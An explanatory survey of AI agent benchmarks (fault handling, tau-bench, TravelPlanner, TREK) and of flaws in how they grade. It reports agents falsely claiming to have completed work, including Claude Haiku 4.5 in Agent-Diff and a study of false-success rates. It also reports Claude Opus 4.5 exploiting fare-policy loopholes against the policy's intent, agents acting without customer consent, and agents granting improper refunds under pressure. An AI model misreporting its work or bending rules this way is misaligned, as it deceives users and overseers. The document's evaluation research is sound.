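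Part of the problem is that agents don't expect faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when nothing broke. When tasks had an explicit temporary fault, it completed 49.0% without a warning about faults and 75.5% with one. The warning helped less with explicit permanent faults, raising its success rate from 27.0% to 39.5%.

ToolMaze and ToolFailBench reward opposite habits. An agent that accepts every tool reply as true does well on ToolFailBench but badly on ToolMaze's implicit faults. A good agent has to judge each reply by its content. It should reject an impossible value, such as a stock count of minus three, but should not reject a revenue figure just because it is unfamiliar.

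Plans can also go out of date when nothing has broken. *CostBench* (2025), a planning benchmark that puts a price on each tool call, can change the user's preferences and the tools' prices and availability during the task. AGIBenchmark tests a simpler case, in which the agent starts with one outdated piece of information, such as the wrong date for a conference, and receives an explicit correction when it first uses it. Agents given the right information from the start succeeded 129 times and failed 231 times. When the information arrived as a correction instead, 52 of those successes became failures and 20 of the failures became successes. Each agent attempted each version only once, so some of these changes are due to chance, but chance alone would not obviously produce so many more new failures than new successes. Most corrections arrived before the agent had committed itself to anything,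 so it usually only had to read the correction and redo its reasoning.

### When a reply leaves the outcome unclear

An agent that receives a sold-out message knows that its purchase failed, but if the purchase times out, the agent does not know whether it holds a ticket.

AGIBenchmark also tests what agents do when they can't tell whether an action worked. Fifteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempted 24 base tasks in several versions, for 1,080 episodes in total. In 12 of the tasks, the agent has to change something in a simulated system, and in one version its first attempt gets an inconclusive reply, such as "processing" in the refund task. The researchers ran each of these tasks twice with the same reply, but the operation had taken effect in only one of the runs. In the refund task, the agent can find out whether the refund went through by checking a list of refunds.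 If it doesn't check, it may resend the request and refund the customer twice, or move on and leave the customer with nothing.

With clear replies, the models completed 70 of 180 episodes on these tasks. With an unclear reply, they completed 67 of 180 when the operation had taken effect but only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. The two strongest models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with clear replies, but with unclear replies one completed 11 of its 24 episodes and the other 12 of 24.

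In the transcripts, agents received the unclear reply in 310 episodes. They first checked the operation's status in 63, first tried again in 12, and did neither in 235, of which they submitted 214 as finished. The double refund was a rarer mistake. A duplicate appeared in at most 17 of the 157 episodes in which the operation had taken effect and the agent saw the unclear reply. All 15 models were small enough to run on a workstation or a single graphics card, and three completed none of the 24 tasks even with clear replies, so these rates shouldn't be read as those of leading systems.

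Stronger models check whether an action went through before repeating it, but checking doesn't always prevent duplicates. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes of simulated office work, such as charging customers and announcing software releases, with instructions to do everything exactly once. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was delayed, they duplicated the action 56% of the time, because an agent could see a timeout, check, find nothing and resend the request before the original arrived.

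Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out a repeated action unless the agent knows how long a request can be delayed. Suppose that an agent always completes the job within *T* seconds when its first request is lost. It must then send a second request by time *T*. Now suppose that the first request is only delayed, and takes effect after *T* plus the time the records need to update. Up to time *T*, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it sends the second request and the action happens twice.

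Tools can prevent duplicate actions that the agent can't prevent itself. An *idempotency key* is a label on a request, and the service carries out requests with the same label only once. When Li changed the tools so that every action at risk of duplication accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. A test that counts double bookings therefore partly measures the booking system, so its author should say whether the tools accept keys.

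In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The agent may not have known that anything was wrong in these cases, but agents also claim success after failures they have seen. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a predetermined tool failure and examined only what they reported afterwards. In 3,600 responses labelled by people, the rate of false success was 22.8% under ordinary instructions, 9.3% when the instructions asked for openness about failures, and 0.8% under a stricter format called a structured evidence contract. How often agents falsely report success evidently depends largely on how the developer asks for the report.

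### The task, the model and the scaffold

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, in each of three scaffolds on all 642 repair tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 to compare the influence of the task, the model and the scaffold. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. All nine combinations had the same containers, 50 minutes per task and one scored attempt at each task.

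The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Nearly all of the remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task. Because the experiment counted only one attempt per combination, it can't separate luck from effects such as one model's particular trouble with one repository.

The small shares for model and scaffold are specific to this set of models and tasks. Every combination solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little difference between models to explain. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on one model. Inkling, for example, solved 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. On the harder, interactive cases in SafeActBench, GLM-5.2 succeeded 35.4% of the time in a general-purpose scaffold and 28.6% in ZCode, the scaffold associated with its model family. The scaffold can also change how many tokens (words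 or pieces of words) a model uses without changing its score much. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved repair in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

Two other results are correlations and should not be read as advice. After controlling for scaffold, programming language and length of run, Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of solving the task. If an agent solves 90% of its tasks, its odds are 9 to 1, and doubling them gives a success rate of about 95%. They also found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median solved run by the same model in the same scaffold.

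Both findings are associations. Nobody assigned some agents to test after their last edit and others not to. An agent whose repair is going well gets as far as a final test, while one that is stuck may still be editing when its time runs out. Some projects are also easier to test, and their bugs may be easier to fix. The controls don't remove differences in task difficulty, which mattered far more than the model or the scaffold. A hard task probably makes an agent both write more tokens and fail more often. Cutting long runs short would save money, but there is no reason to think it would repair more code.

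To find out whether an agent's habit helps, researchers have to change it. Chen and colleagues came close to doing this by telling models whether to write new test files. When told to write one for each issue, GPT-5.2 began doing so on 93% of the issues and solved 359 of 500, as many as before. It solved 27 issues it had previously failed, but failed 27 it had previously solved. When told not to write any, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 13 and 9 fewer issues, respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance, and Kimi K2 Thinking read 49% fewer tokens. But the agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether running a test after the last edit helps.

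## Judging a booking by the state of the database

A test can grade a booking agent by comparing the record it leaves with the one a correct agent would have left. Yao and colleagues built τ-bench around this comparison in 2024, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. At least four groups have since checked the airline tasks for mistakes, and all found some.

### The parts of an airline task

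The database holds invented records of 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. Neither the agent nor the customer can see it directly. The agent has 13 tools. Six change the database, for instance by booking or cancelling a reservation, five look up information, and the other two are a calculator and a way to hand the customer over to a human.

The agent also receives the airline's written policy on matters such as refunds, baggage and payment. The tools enforce some of these rules, for example by returning an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply the other rules itself. For example, it has to work out how many bags to charge for, based on the free allowance for the customer's cabin and membership tier.

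GPT-4 plays the customer. It receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls, so it can't check whether the agent has done what it reports. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent has taken 30 actions.

Yao and colleagues tested how much the policy mattered by removing it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. GPT-3.5 scored 10.8% on the airline tasks with the policy and 9.6% without it, so it had probably made little use of the rules.

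### The reward

Each trial earns a reward of 1 or 0:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to a reference database, and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. The formula multiplies them, so an agent that scores 0 on either one fails.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else, and includes "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in its messages.

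The basic economy task shows how the first factor works. Mia Li has a ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. If the agent can't change the ticket, she wants it to cancel and rebook. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets and forbids cancelling them more than 24 hours after booking. She booked at 18:00 on 14 May and the conversation takes place at 15:00 on 15 May, 21 hours later, so the agent can still cancel.

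| What the agent does | Final database | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the ticket directly | Old reservation with a new destination | Fail |
| Refuses the change and stops there | No change | Fail |
| Explains the rule, gets her consent, cancels and rebooks | Old reservation cancelled, correct new one added | Pass |
| Cancels, then rebooks for the wrong day | Old reservation cancelled, wrong new one added | Fail |
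| Cancels and rebooks correctly without asking her | Old reservation cancelled, correct new one added | Pass |

The last agent passes even though it never got her consent. Because of such cases, Yao and colleagues say a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success.

The right outcome also depends on details the agent has to look up. If Mia Li had called at 19:00, the 24 hours would have been over. Unless another rule let her cancel, the correct outcome would have been an unchanged database, and the agent that refused and stopped would have passed.

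The second factor only searches for pieces of text, so an agent would pass if it listed every plausible amount of money or wrote "you will not save 54.04". Zhu and colleagues warn against both problems in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines for people who build or use these tests.

### One permitted outcome for each customer

The comparison is fair only if a task has exactly one correct final database. If the instructions don't specify how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one trial and a gift card in the next, and an agent that does everything right will fail one of the trials.

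To remove such gaps, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the transcript, and reworded the instruction wherever the conversation could have gone another way. They repeated this until they saw no ambiguity. For the retail tasks, they also ran more than 40 trials of each task and checked every task that the agent rarely or never solved. Details such as the water bottle customer's rule about saving the most money make the outcome unique.

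Grading a booking by the state of the database costs almost nothing, so researchers can run a task dozens of times without paying anyone to read the results. The agent can also conduct the conversation in any way, since only the database changes and the required information count toward the grade.

Judging a booking by the final state of the database limits the kinds of customer the test can include. Someone who says that any morning flight will do can't appear, because several final databases would satisfy her. An agent therefore gets no credit for choosing well among acceptable flights. Writing the tasks is also slow and requires close knowledge of the policy, which helps explain why there are only 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues add that using one model's transcripts to refine the instructions may have introduced a bias.

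A unique answer also requires the simulated customer to follow its instructions. For *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two people review each of 100 airline conversations. The reviewers found that the simulated customer made errors in 47, and that in 13 the error prevented the agent from completing the task. If that 13% rate held generally, a perfect agent would score about 87%.

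τ²-bench also has a new set of tasks in telephone support, where the simulated customer has tools of her own. The agent might ask her to turn off airplane mode, and she can do so only by calling the tool that changes her simulated phone. This kept her closer to her instructions: she made errors in 8 of 50 conversations, 3 of them critical. The grader in these tasks doesn't require one exact database. It checks stated conditions, such as whether the phone now has service, and so accepts any sequence of steps that produces them.

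### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks in a test by Zhu and colleagues. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models Yao and colleagues had tested a year earlier, passed 35.2%.

An agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than GPT-4o's 35.2%. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks that required work, whereas the empty agent could pass only those that required none. But readers who don't know the empty agent's score could think GPT-4o got about a third of the way to a perfect score. A benchmark of this kind should report the score of an agent that does nothing, so that readers can compare other scores with it.

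Test authors can also ensure that a silent agent fails by requiring it to tell the customer why it is refusing, or by checking the transcript to see whether it looked up the reservation first. τ²-bench supports both checks, since a task's grader can include statements about the conversation for a model to verify and a list of tool calls that must appear in the transcript.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist divides such faults into two groups. A test lacks *task validity* if an agent can succeed without the ability under test, or can fail despite having it. It lacks *outcome validity* if a passing grade doesn't mean the agent completed the task. They put the empty agent's success in the first group, because it passed without knowing anything about airline tickets.

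For graders that compare states, the checklist has three requirements:

- The reference should cover every state that a successful agent could produce.
- The grader should check the parts of the environment that the agent ought to leave alone as well as the parts it ought to change.
- The required change should be complex enough that a trivial action can't produce it.

τ-bench meets the second requirement by comparing the whole database. It depends on carefully worded instructions for the first, and a task whose correct outcome is no change can't meet the third. Other benchmarks fared no better overall. Of the ten that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On one of them, a set of freelance programming jobs called SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any job.

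### A loophole in the fare rules

An exact comparison can also fail an agent for helping the customer. In its November 2025 system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the model had found two ways around the ban on changing basic economy tickets in τ²-bench.

One workaround was to cancel the ticket and book another, which the model reasoned wasn't a modification. The other used the cabin rules. The policy doesn't let passengers change a basic economy flight, but it lets them pay to move to a higher cabin, where changes are allowed. The model upgraded the customer and then changed her flight. It could then move her back down. These tasks counted only a refusal as correct, so the agent failed even though the customer got the flight she wanted.

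Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), called the cabin upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)". But the system card itself says the model exploited loopholes, against the apparent intent of the policy.

Whether the grade was wrong depends on whether the agent was supposed to follow the written policy or the airline's intent. The written policy allowed the upgrade, so by that standard the grader rejected a good solution. An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that nobody changes them would probably say the agent gave away something it shouldn't have. The fault lies mainly with the task, because the agent had only the text to go on. When Anthropic reworded the policy to forbid any route to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes.

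The other route, cancelling and rebooking, is a problem for the benchmark because it is what the agent should do for Mia Li. In her task, the customer's instructions name it as her second choice, and the ticket is less than 24 hours old. An agent that has learned to handle her request correctly could easily do the same in a task where only a refusal passes.

Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks that addressed the loopholes and other faults in the set-up and grading. It then ran three of its models on both versions.

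| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 looks no better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it scores ten points higher on the corrected ones. Anthropic wrote the corrections after seeing how its own model failed, so outside checks of the tasks are stronger evidence. However, Anthropic recommends not using the original airline tasks to compare models at all, which goes against its own interest in a good headline number.

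### Half the tasks were flawed

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, ran such a check on the original τ-bench airline tasks, using results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, since either pattern suggests a problem with the task. Two model judges then read transcripts of failed trials along with the policy and the reference answer, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

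They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket when the customer had no qualifying reason. Eight had ambiguous instructions. In one, the customer doesn't want to "waste" a travel certificate, but the task doesn't define what counts as wasting it. In another, the customer doesn't say which reservation to cancel.

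The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. One tool for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin. In two tasks, the grader rejected correct actions because it mishandled a value's data type. An agent can do nothing about these faults, even if it understands the customer perfectly.

The researchers measured performance by *pass^5*, the chance that an agent passes a task in all five trials. The average across the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

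Removing the flawed tasks roughly doubled the score because they were close to impossible to pass reliably. An average of 20.8% over all 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 tasks passed every time, and 40.0% of the 25 sound tasks is 10. The remaining 0.4 is only 1.6% of the 25 flawed tasks.

The exact number of flawed tasks is uncertain. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon had already audited the same tasks and flagged 24 (*SABER*, 2025). The two audits agree on 20 flawed tasks and 21 sound ones, and disagree on the other nine. The model judges flagged more tasks than either group of people, with 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a public leaderboard for agents, lists 24 flawed tasks and reports separate results for the other 26.

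The judges in Kirgis and colleagues' study also reviewed only trials that the grader had marked as failures. This is a good way to find false rejections, but it can't find bad work that passed. Even without the 25 flawed tasks, the empty agent might still pass many of the others.

*SABER* also examined where agents go wrong in τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues separated actions that change the database, such as a cancellation, from those that only read it. For three models, each additional deviation from the expected number of changes lowered the odds of success by 55% to 92% on the airline tasks. One such deviation would reduce a 75% chance of success, or odds of 3 to 1, to between 57% and 19%. The grading method partly explains this result, since the grader compares databases and a mistaken look-up can't alter one. The result still suggests that developers should put safeguards, such as a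 request for confirmation, just before the agent changes something.

### Customers who push for an exception

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to press the agent for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a model judge to find the trials in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

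An improper refund changes the database, so the grader fails the agent. But it gives the same 0 to an agent that wrongly refuses a valid request. An airline might tolerate some wrong refusals, which a human can correct later, but be unable to deploy an agent that gives money to anyone who insists. The pass rate doesn't show which kind of mistake an agent tends to make.

Thirteen tasks are too few to rank models precisely, and both models are now old. The simulated customers also followed a script. Real customers who learned that persistence worked would tell others, so the rate of improper refunds could rise after an agent went into service.

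### Repairs and current scores

Sierra, the company behind the τ-bench series, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with repairs to the older tasks. The repairs correct wrong reference answers, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading. *tau3 bench*, documentation for EvalScope's testing tools, puts the number of repairs at more than 75. In its announcement, Sierra credits many of them to outside audits, especially Amazon's, and to contributions from users, including Anthropic.

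Scores on the airline tasks have risen substantially since 2024, when GPT-4o scored 35.2%. GPT-4.1 reached 56% on τ²-bench's version in June 2025. Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 79.9% on 29 October 2026 on *τ²-Bench Airline*, a leaderboard run by OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists Kolibri-1, from the German company Aleph Alpha, at 76.7% the same month.

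Claude Fable 5's score can't be compared directly with the higher 87.8% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved almost a year earlier, because Anthropic had corrected the tasks and used its own simulated customer, Claude Opus 4.1 with extra instructions. An airline score means little without the version of the tasks and the name of the model that played the customer. OpenRouter runs the tasks to compare the companies that host models rather than the models' ability, because the same model can give different results on different companies' servers.

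τ³-bench also adds harder tasks with the same kind of grader. In its banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, some of which describe tools that don't appear in its list. A disputed payment might require it to freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit in the right order, and the grader checks whether the database has the correct updates. When the test came out, GPT-5.2 had the best score, about 25%. Given exactly the documents it needed, it still reached only 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. By October, Kolibri-1 had scored 38.1% on the banking tasks.

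Another addition has the agent talk to customers over a noisy line, with interruptions. In these conditions, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the tasks, while text agents completed about 54% without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it may be unable to identify the customer, and then it can't do anything else she asks.

### Grading the changes instead of the final state

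A grader can allow more than one correct outcome if it examines what changed in the database. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and wrote 224 tasks for them. Their harness records the whole database before and after each trial and lists every row the agent added, deleted or altered.

The task's author writes conditions that this list must meet. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and add a tag to the correctly filed one, so the list must show one deletion and one update with the right details. Any change that no condition covers counts as a side effect, unless the author has marked it as harmless, such as an automatic timestamp update. A single side effect reduces the task's score to zero, so an agent that meets eight of ten conditions but also deletes an unrelated file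 gets 0 instead of 8.

τ-bench requires the entire final database to match the reference, so an agent that makes an unrelated cancellation fails. Pysklo and colleagues incorrectly describe it as checking only the intended change and missing unrelated ones. The advantage of their method is that it rejects unrelated changes while allowing some variation in the intended one. A booking task could require one new reservation to San Francisco on a given date and accept any seat, but still fail an agent that changed another customer's ticket.

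Whoever writes the test still has to foresee every legitimate change. Claude Opus 4.5's cabin upgrade would also fail under this method unless the test included a condition that allowed it.

Of nine models tested without documentation for the services, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best, with 88.1% of the available points (counting partial credit) and 76% of the tasks completed in full. Llama-4-Scout came last, with 38.0% of the points and 29% of the tasks. In one trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to put files into a shared hub. It called the wrong part of the service, got empty replies and reported that it had finished, although the list of changes showed that it hadn't.

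### Copies of real websites

τ-bench and Agent-Diff give the agent tools or let it write code, but many booking sites offer only pages to click through. A test on a live site would make real purchases, and the site could change between one trial and the next. REAL, a benchmark from 2025, therefore uses replicas of 11 popular sites, such as Omnizon for Amazon and Udriver for Uber.

*Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) describes its 112 tasks and two kinds of grader. If the agent has to do something, such as place an order, a script checks the state of the site. If it has to find information, a model judge compares its answer with a rubric. In earlier tests, the best models scored about 41% in simple scaffolds. Giving one agent a memory of procedures that had worked before raised its average from 40.3% to 44.1%.

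A model judge can be more accurate than a script that checks the state. *WAREX* (2025), which tested web agents under unreliable conditions, used REAL's model judge for all 112 tasks because it found the judge more accurate than the script, which inspects the data the site saves in the browser.

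## Judging an itinerary against a list of constraints

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, uses a program to check each plan against a list of constraints and passes any plan that satisfies them all. It doesn't compare the result with one correct database, because a request such as planning five days in Texas on a fixed budget has many good answers.

### TravelPlanner's tools and rules

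Each of TravelPlanner's 1,225 requests describes a trip of three, five or seven days. On the longer trips, the agent has to choose two or three cities in a given state. It has a notebook for saving what it finds and six search tools, which cover cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. The tools search a fixed collection of nearly four million records, so every agent sees the same flights and prices. An agent that hasn't delivered a plan after 30 steps fails.

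The program checks eight *commonsense constraints*, which apply to every trip although the request doesn't mention them, and any of five *hard constraints* that the request states. The easiest requests state only a budget, and no request states all five. The last column shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the original study, met each constraint on the hardest requests.

| Constraint | Kind | What the plan must do | GPT-4-Turbo |
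|---|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | Commonsense | Use only flights, hotels and places in the records | 33.9% |
| Complete information | Commonsense | Leave out nothing essential, such as a night's accommodation | 58.0% |
| Within current city | Commonsense | Keep each day's activities in that day's city | 68.3% |
| Reasonable city route | Commonsense | Move between cities in a sensible way | 54.9% |
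| Diverse restaurants | Commonsense | Never repeat a restaurant | 86.8% |
| Diverse attractions | Commonsense | Never repeat an attraction | 94.0% |
| Non-conflicting transport | Commonsense | Avoid clashes, such as flying on a trip by private car | 83.1% |
| Minimum nights | Commonsense | Stay as long as each property requires | 51.1% |
| Budget | Hard | Stay within the total | 4.4% |
| Room rule | Hard | Respect needs such as bringing a pet | 11.3% |
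| Room type | Hard | Book the requested type of room | 13.8% |
| Cuisine | Hard | Include the requested cuisines | 11.4% |
| Transport | Hard | Obey a ban on flying or driving | 18.6% |

Twenty graduate students wrote a valid plan for each request, so every request has at least one solution. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because their first budgets might have been too high.

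The agent writes its plan in ordinary language, and GPT-4-Turbo converts it into a structured form that the checking program can read. The program applies fixed rules, but a mistake in the conversion could cause it to reject a good plan or miss a fault.

### Micro and macro pass rates

TravelPlanner reports four kinds of score. The *delivery rate* is the share of requests for which the agent produces a plan at all. The next two measure how well the plans meet the constraints:

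micro pass rate = constraints met across all plans / constraints that apply across all plans

macro pass rate = plans that meet every constraint / all plans tested

Xie and colleagues calculate both rates separately for commonsense and hard constraints. The *final pass rate* is the share of plans that meet every constraint of both kinds.

No real request has all thirteen constraints, but suppose an agent writes ten plans to which all thirteen apply, and each plan breaks exactly one. Of the program's 130 checks, 120 pass (92.3%), but the final pass rate is 0%. If one plan had broken ten constraints and the other nine had broken none, 92.3% of the checks would still pass, but the final pass rate would be 90%. The share of checks that pass is therefore a poor guide to how many plans a traveller could use.

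The macro rates can also be higher than the final pass rate. If five of the ten plans break a commonsense constraint and the other five break a hard one, both macro rates are 50% but the final pass rate is 0%.

A developer can improve one rate while making another worse. In the 2026 paper *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, refining the agent's plans raised the final pass rate from 25% to 35%, but the share of commonsense checks that passed fell from 88.9% to 81.1%. Both final pass rates are multiples of 5%, so the sample may have been as small as 20 plans, in which case the improvement amounts to two plans.

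On the 1,000 test requests in 2024, GPT-4-Turbo delivered a plan 93.1% of the time. It met 63.3% of the commonsense constraints, but only 2.0% of its plans met all of them. It met 10.5% of the hard constraints, and 5.5% of its plans met all of those. Its final pass rate was 0.6%, or six plans. The all-or-nothing rule explains only part of this low score, since the model missed nearly nine in ten hard constraints. A simple program that always minimised cost met all the hard constraints on 31.8% of requests, but it broke at least one commonsense constraint every time.

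Many of GPT-4-Turbo's problems began with its searches. For three-day trips, it saved an average of 0.7 flight searches in its notebook, while the reference plans needed two. When Xie and colleagues chose the cities and supplied all the necessary information, its final pass rate rose to 4.4%, so most of the difficulty remained even when it didn't have to search.

### Higher scores from added planners and checkers

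Current systems do far better, mainly because developers have surrounded the model with software that plans and checks. The table compares these systems with *ReAct*, a simple loop in which one model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The validation set has 180 requests and the test set 1,000.

| System | Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.2% | – |
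| ReAct | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4% | 35.0% |
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B, with extra training | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| State-Centric Decision Process | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.7% | – |
| State-Centric Decision Process | GPT-4o | 65.6% | – |

The highest score, 65.6% with GPT-4o, comes from *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026). Its system makes the agent state what should be true after its next action, take the action, and then check whether it is true. Before the model chooses among options, the system removes any that would break the budget or another constraint. The same small Gemini model scored 54.5 points higher with this system than in the simple loop, so the 65.6% reflects the software around GPT-4o much more than GPT-4o's own planning.

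*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) has the best test-set result in the table. A coordinator divides the trip among planners that work in parallel, each on one day, and a program rejects any choice that would exceed the shared budget or repeat a venue. A system with the same model, training and tools that planned the days in sequence scored about 44%, which is 8.67 points lower. Parallel planning therefore helped, but most of the score didn't depend on it.

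*ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with separate agents that search, list the constraints, write a plan and check it. On the validation set, one check raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 20.6% to 29.4%, and three checks raised it only to 31.1%. Rechecking a plan helps little if the agent never found a suitable hotel, and the score reached 44.4% when a failed check could trigger a new search.

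None of these three studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the ReAct scores don't show how well those models would plan without help.

### Natural Plan and the single right answer

By contrast, *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) puts all the flight information in the prompt and adds enough constraints that only one itinerary is possible. A program extracts the dates and cities from the model's answer and passes it only if they all match that itinerary.

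In one task, the traveller has 14 days for three cities. She wants six days in Florence, where she will meet a friend between day 9 and day 14, and five days each in Barcelona and Helsinki. Direct flights connect Barcelona with the other two cities, but not Florence with Helsinki. The answer is Helsinki on days 1 to 5, Barcelona on days 5 to 9 and Florence on days 9 to 14. The stays add up to 16 days because each flight day counts in both cities. GPT-4o's itinerary started in Barcelona and later included a flight from Helsinki to Florence that didn't exist.

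Exact matching detects any departure from the stored answer, even if nobody wrote a rule for that mistake, and it needs no language model. But it scores a nearly correct answer the same as nonsense, doesn't identify the broken constraint, and fails good answers whenever more than one is valid. In a calendar example printed in the paper, the task is to find half an hour when two people are free on Monday, and the stored answer is 9:30 to 10:00. By the schedules given, 10:00 to 10:30 and several afternoon slots also work, and a constraint checker would accept them all because the request doesn't require the earliest.

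The best trip-planning score in 2024 was Gemini 1.5 Pro's 34.8%. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the matching program with a model judge that compared each answer with the stored one. They report 98.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored above 80% on the benchmark's two other tasks, so it seems unlikely that it scored 5.3% because it couldn't plan. It may have counted the flight days differently, or the judge may have misread its answers. Separate results for each constraint would have helped to settle this.

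### TREK's fixed rules and impossible requests

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades plans without using language models. The agent submits its plan as structured data, and the same plan always gets the same score. The researchers invented its 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars so that prices, places and schedules would be consistent. The agent can query the travel-time calculator that the grader uses to check in advance whether a connection will count as feasible.

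The benchmark has 533 solvable tasks, and its developers supply a plan for each that gets a perfect score. A panel of ten doctoral researchers and five people from the travel industry rated these plans for realism, giving them an average of 4.25 out of 5. The developers revised the plans that the panel disputed or rated poorly.

Another 267 requests are impossible. Some name a hotel that doesn't exist, some require a flight between cities that no airline connects, and some set a budget below the lowest possible cost. The agent passes only if it refuses and correctly identifies why the request is impossible. An agent that did nothing would fail every task, unlike in τ-bench. One that always blamed the budget would pass only a third of the impossible requests.

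GPT-5.6, the best of 15 models, produced perfect plans for 46.2% of the solvable tasks and correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible ones. The median model solved 6.6% of the solvable tasks. Qi and colleagues report the rates for solvable and impossible tasks separately. Combining them would give GPT-5.6 a score of 63%, which would overstate its planning ability.

Most of GPT-5.6's failures concerned needs that the traveller hadn't stated. The grader links each type of traveller, such as a family with children, to a list of facilities, and checks that the agent's booking includes at least one of them. GPT-5.6 fully met these needs in 46.3% of the tasks that included them. On every other part of the grade, it succeeded at least 86.7% of the time.

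Qi and colleagues argue that a perfect score is attainable, so any lost points are the agent's fault. But a reference plan that passes proves only that the task has a solution, and the grader could still reject other good plans. The risk is greatest for unstated needs, because the researchers decided what each type of traveller requires. A family might be happy in a hotel with none of the listed facilities. The researchers had already dropped one set of their own assumptions, a list of 19 pairs of traveller types that supposedly couldn't go together, partly because several pairs relied on stereotypes about age or disability.

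### Simulating the whole trip

Two plans can meet the same constraints and still differ greatly in quality, since one may cross the city four times a day when the other groups nearby sights together. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates the complete trip, using travel times from a map service and estimates of queues. The simulation can show that a delay at one stop makes the next part of the plan impossible. It can also show that a badly placed hotel wastes the following morning, a problem that a grader checking each day separately would miss.

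They score each plan with 22 measures in six dimensions.

| Dimension | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of attractions that don't exist in the records |
| Compliance | Whether the trip stays within budget |
| Temporality | Share of the trip spent visiting attractions |
| Spatiality | Length of the route compared with the best possible one |
| Economy | Value of the experiences relative to their cost |
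| Utility | Variety of experiences |

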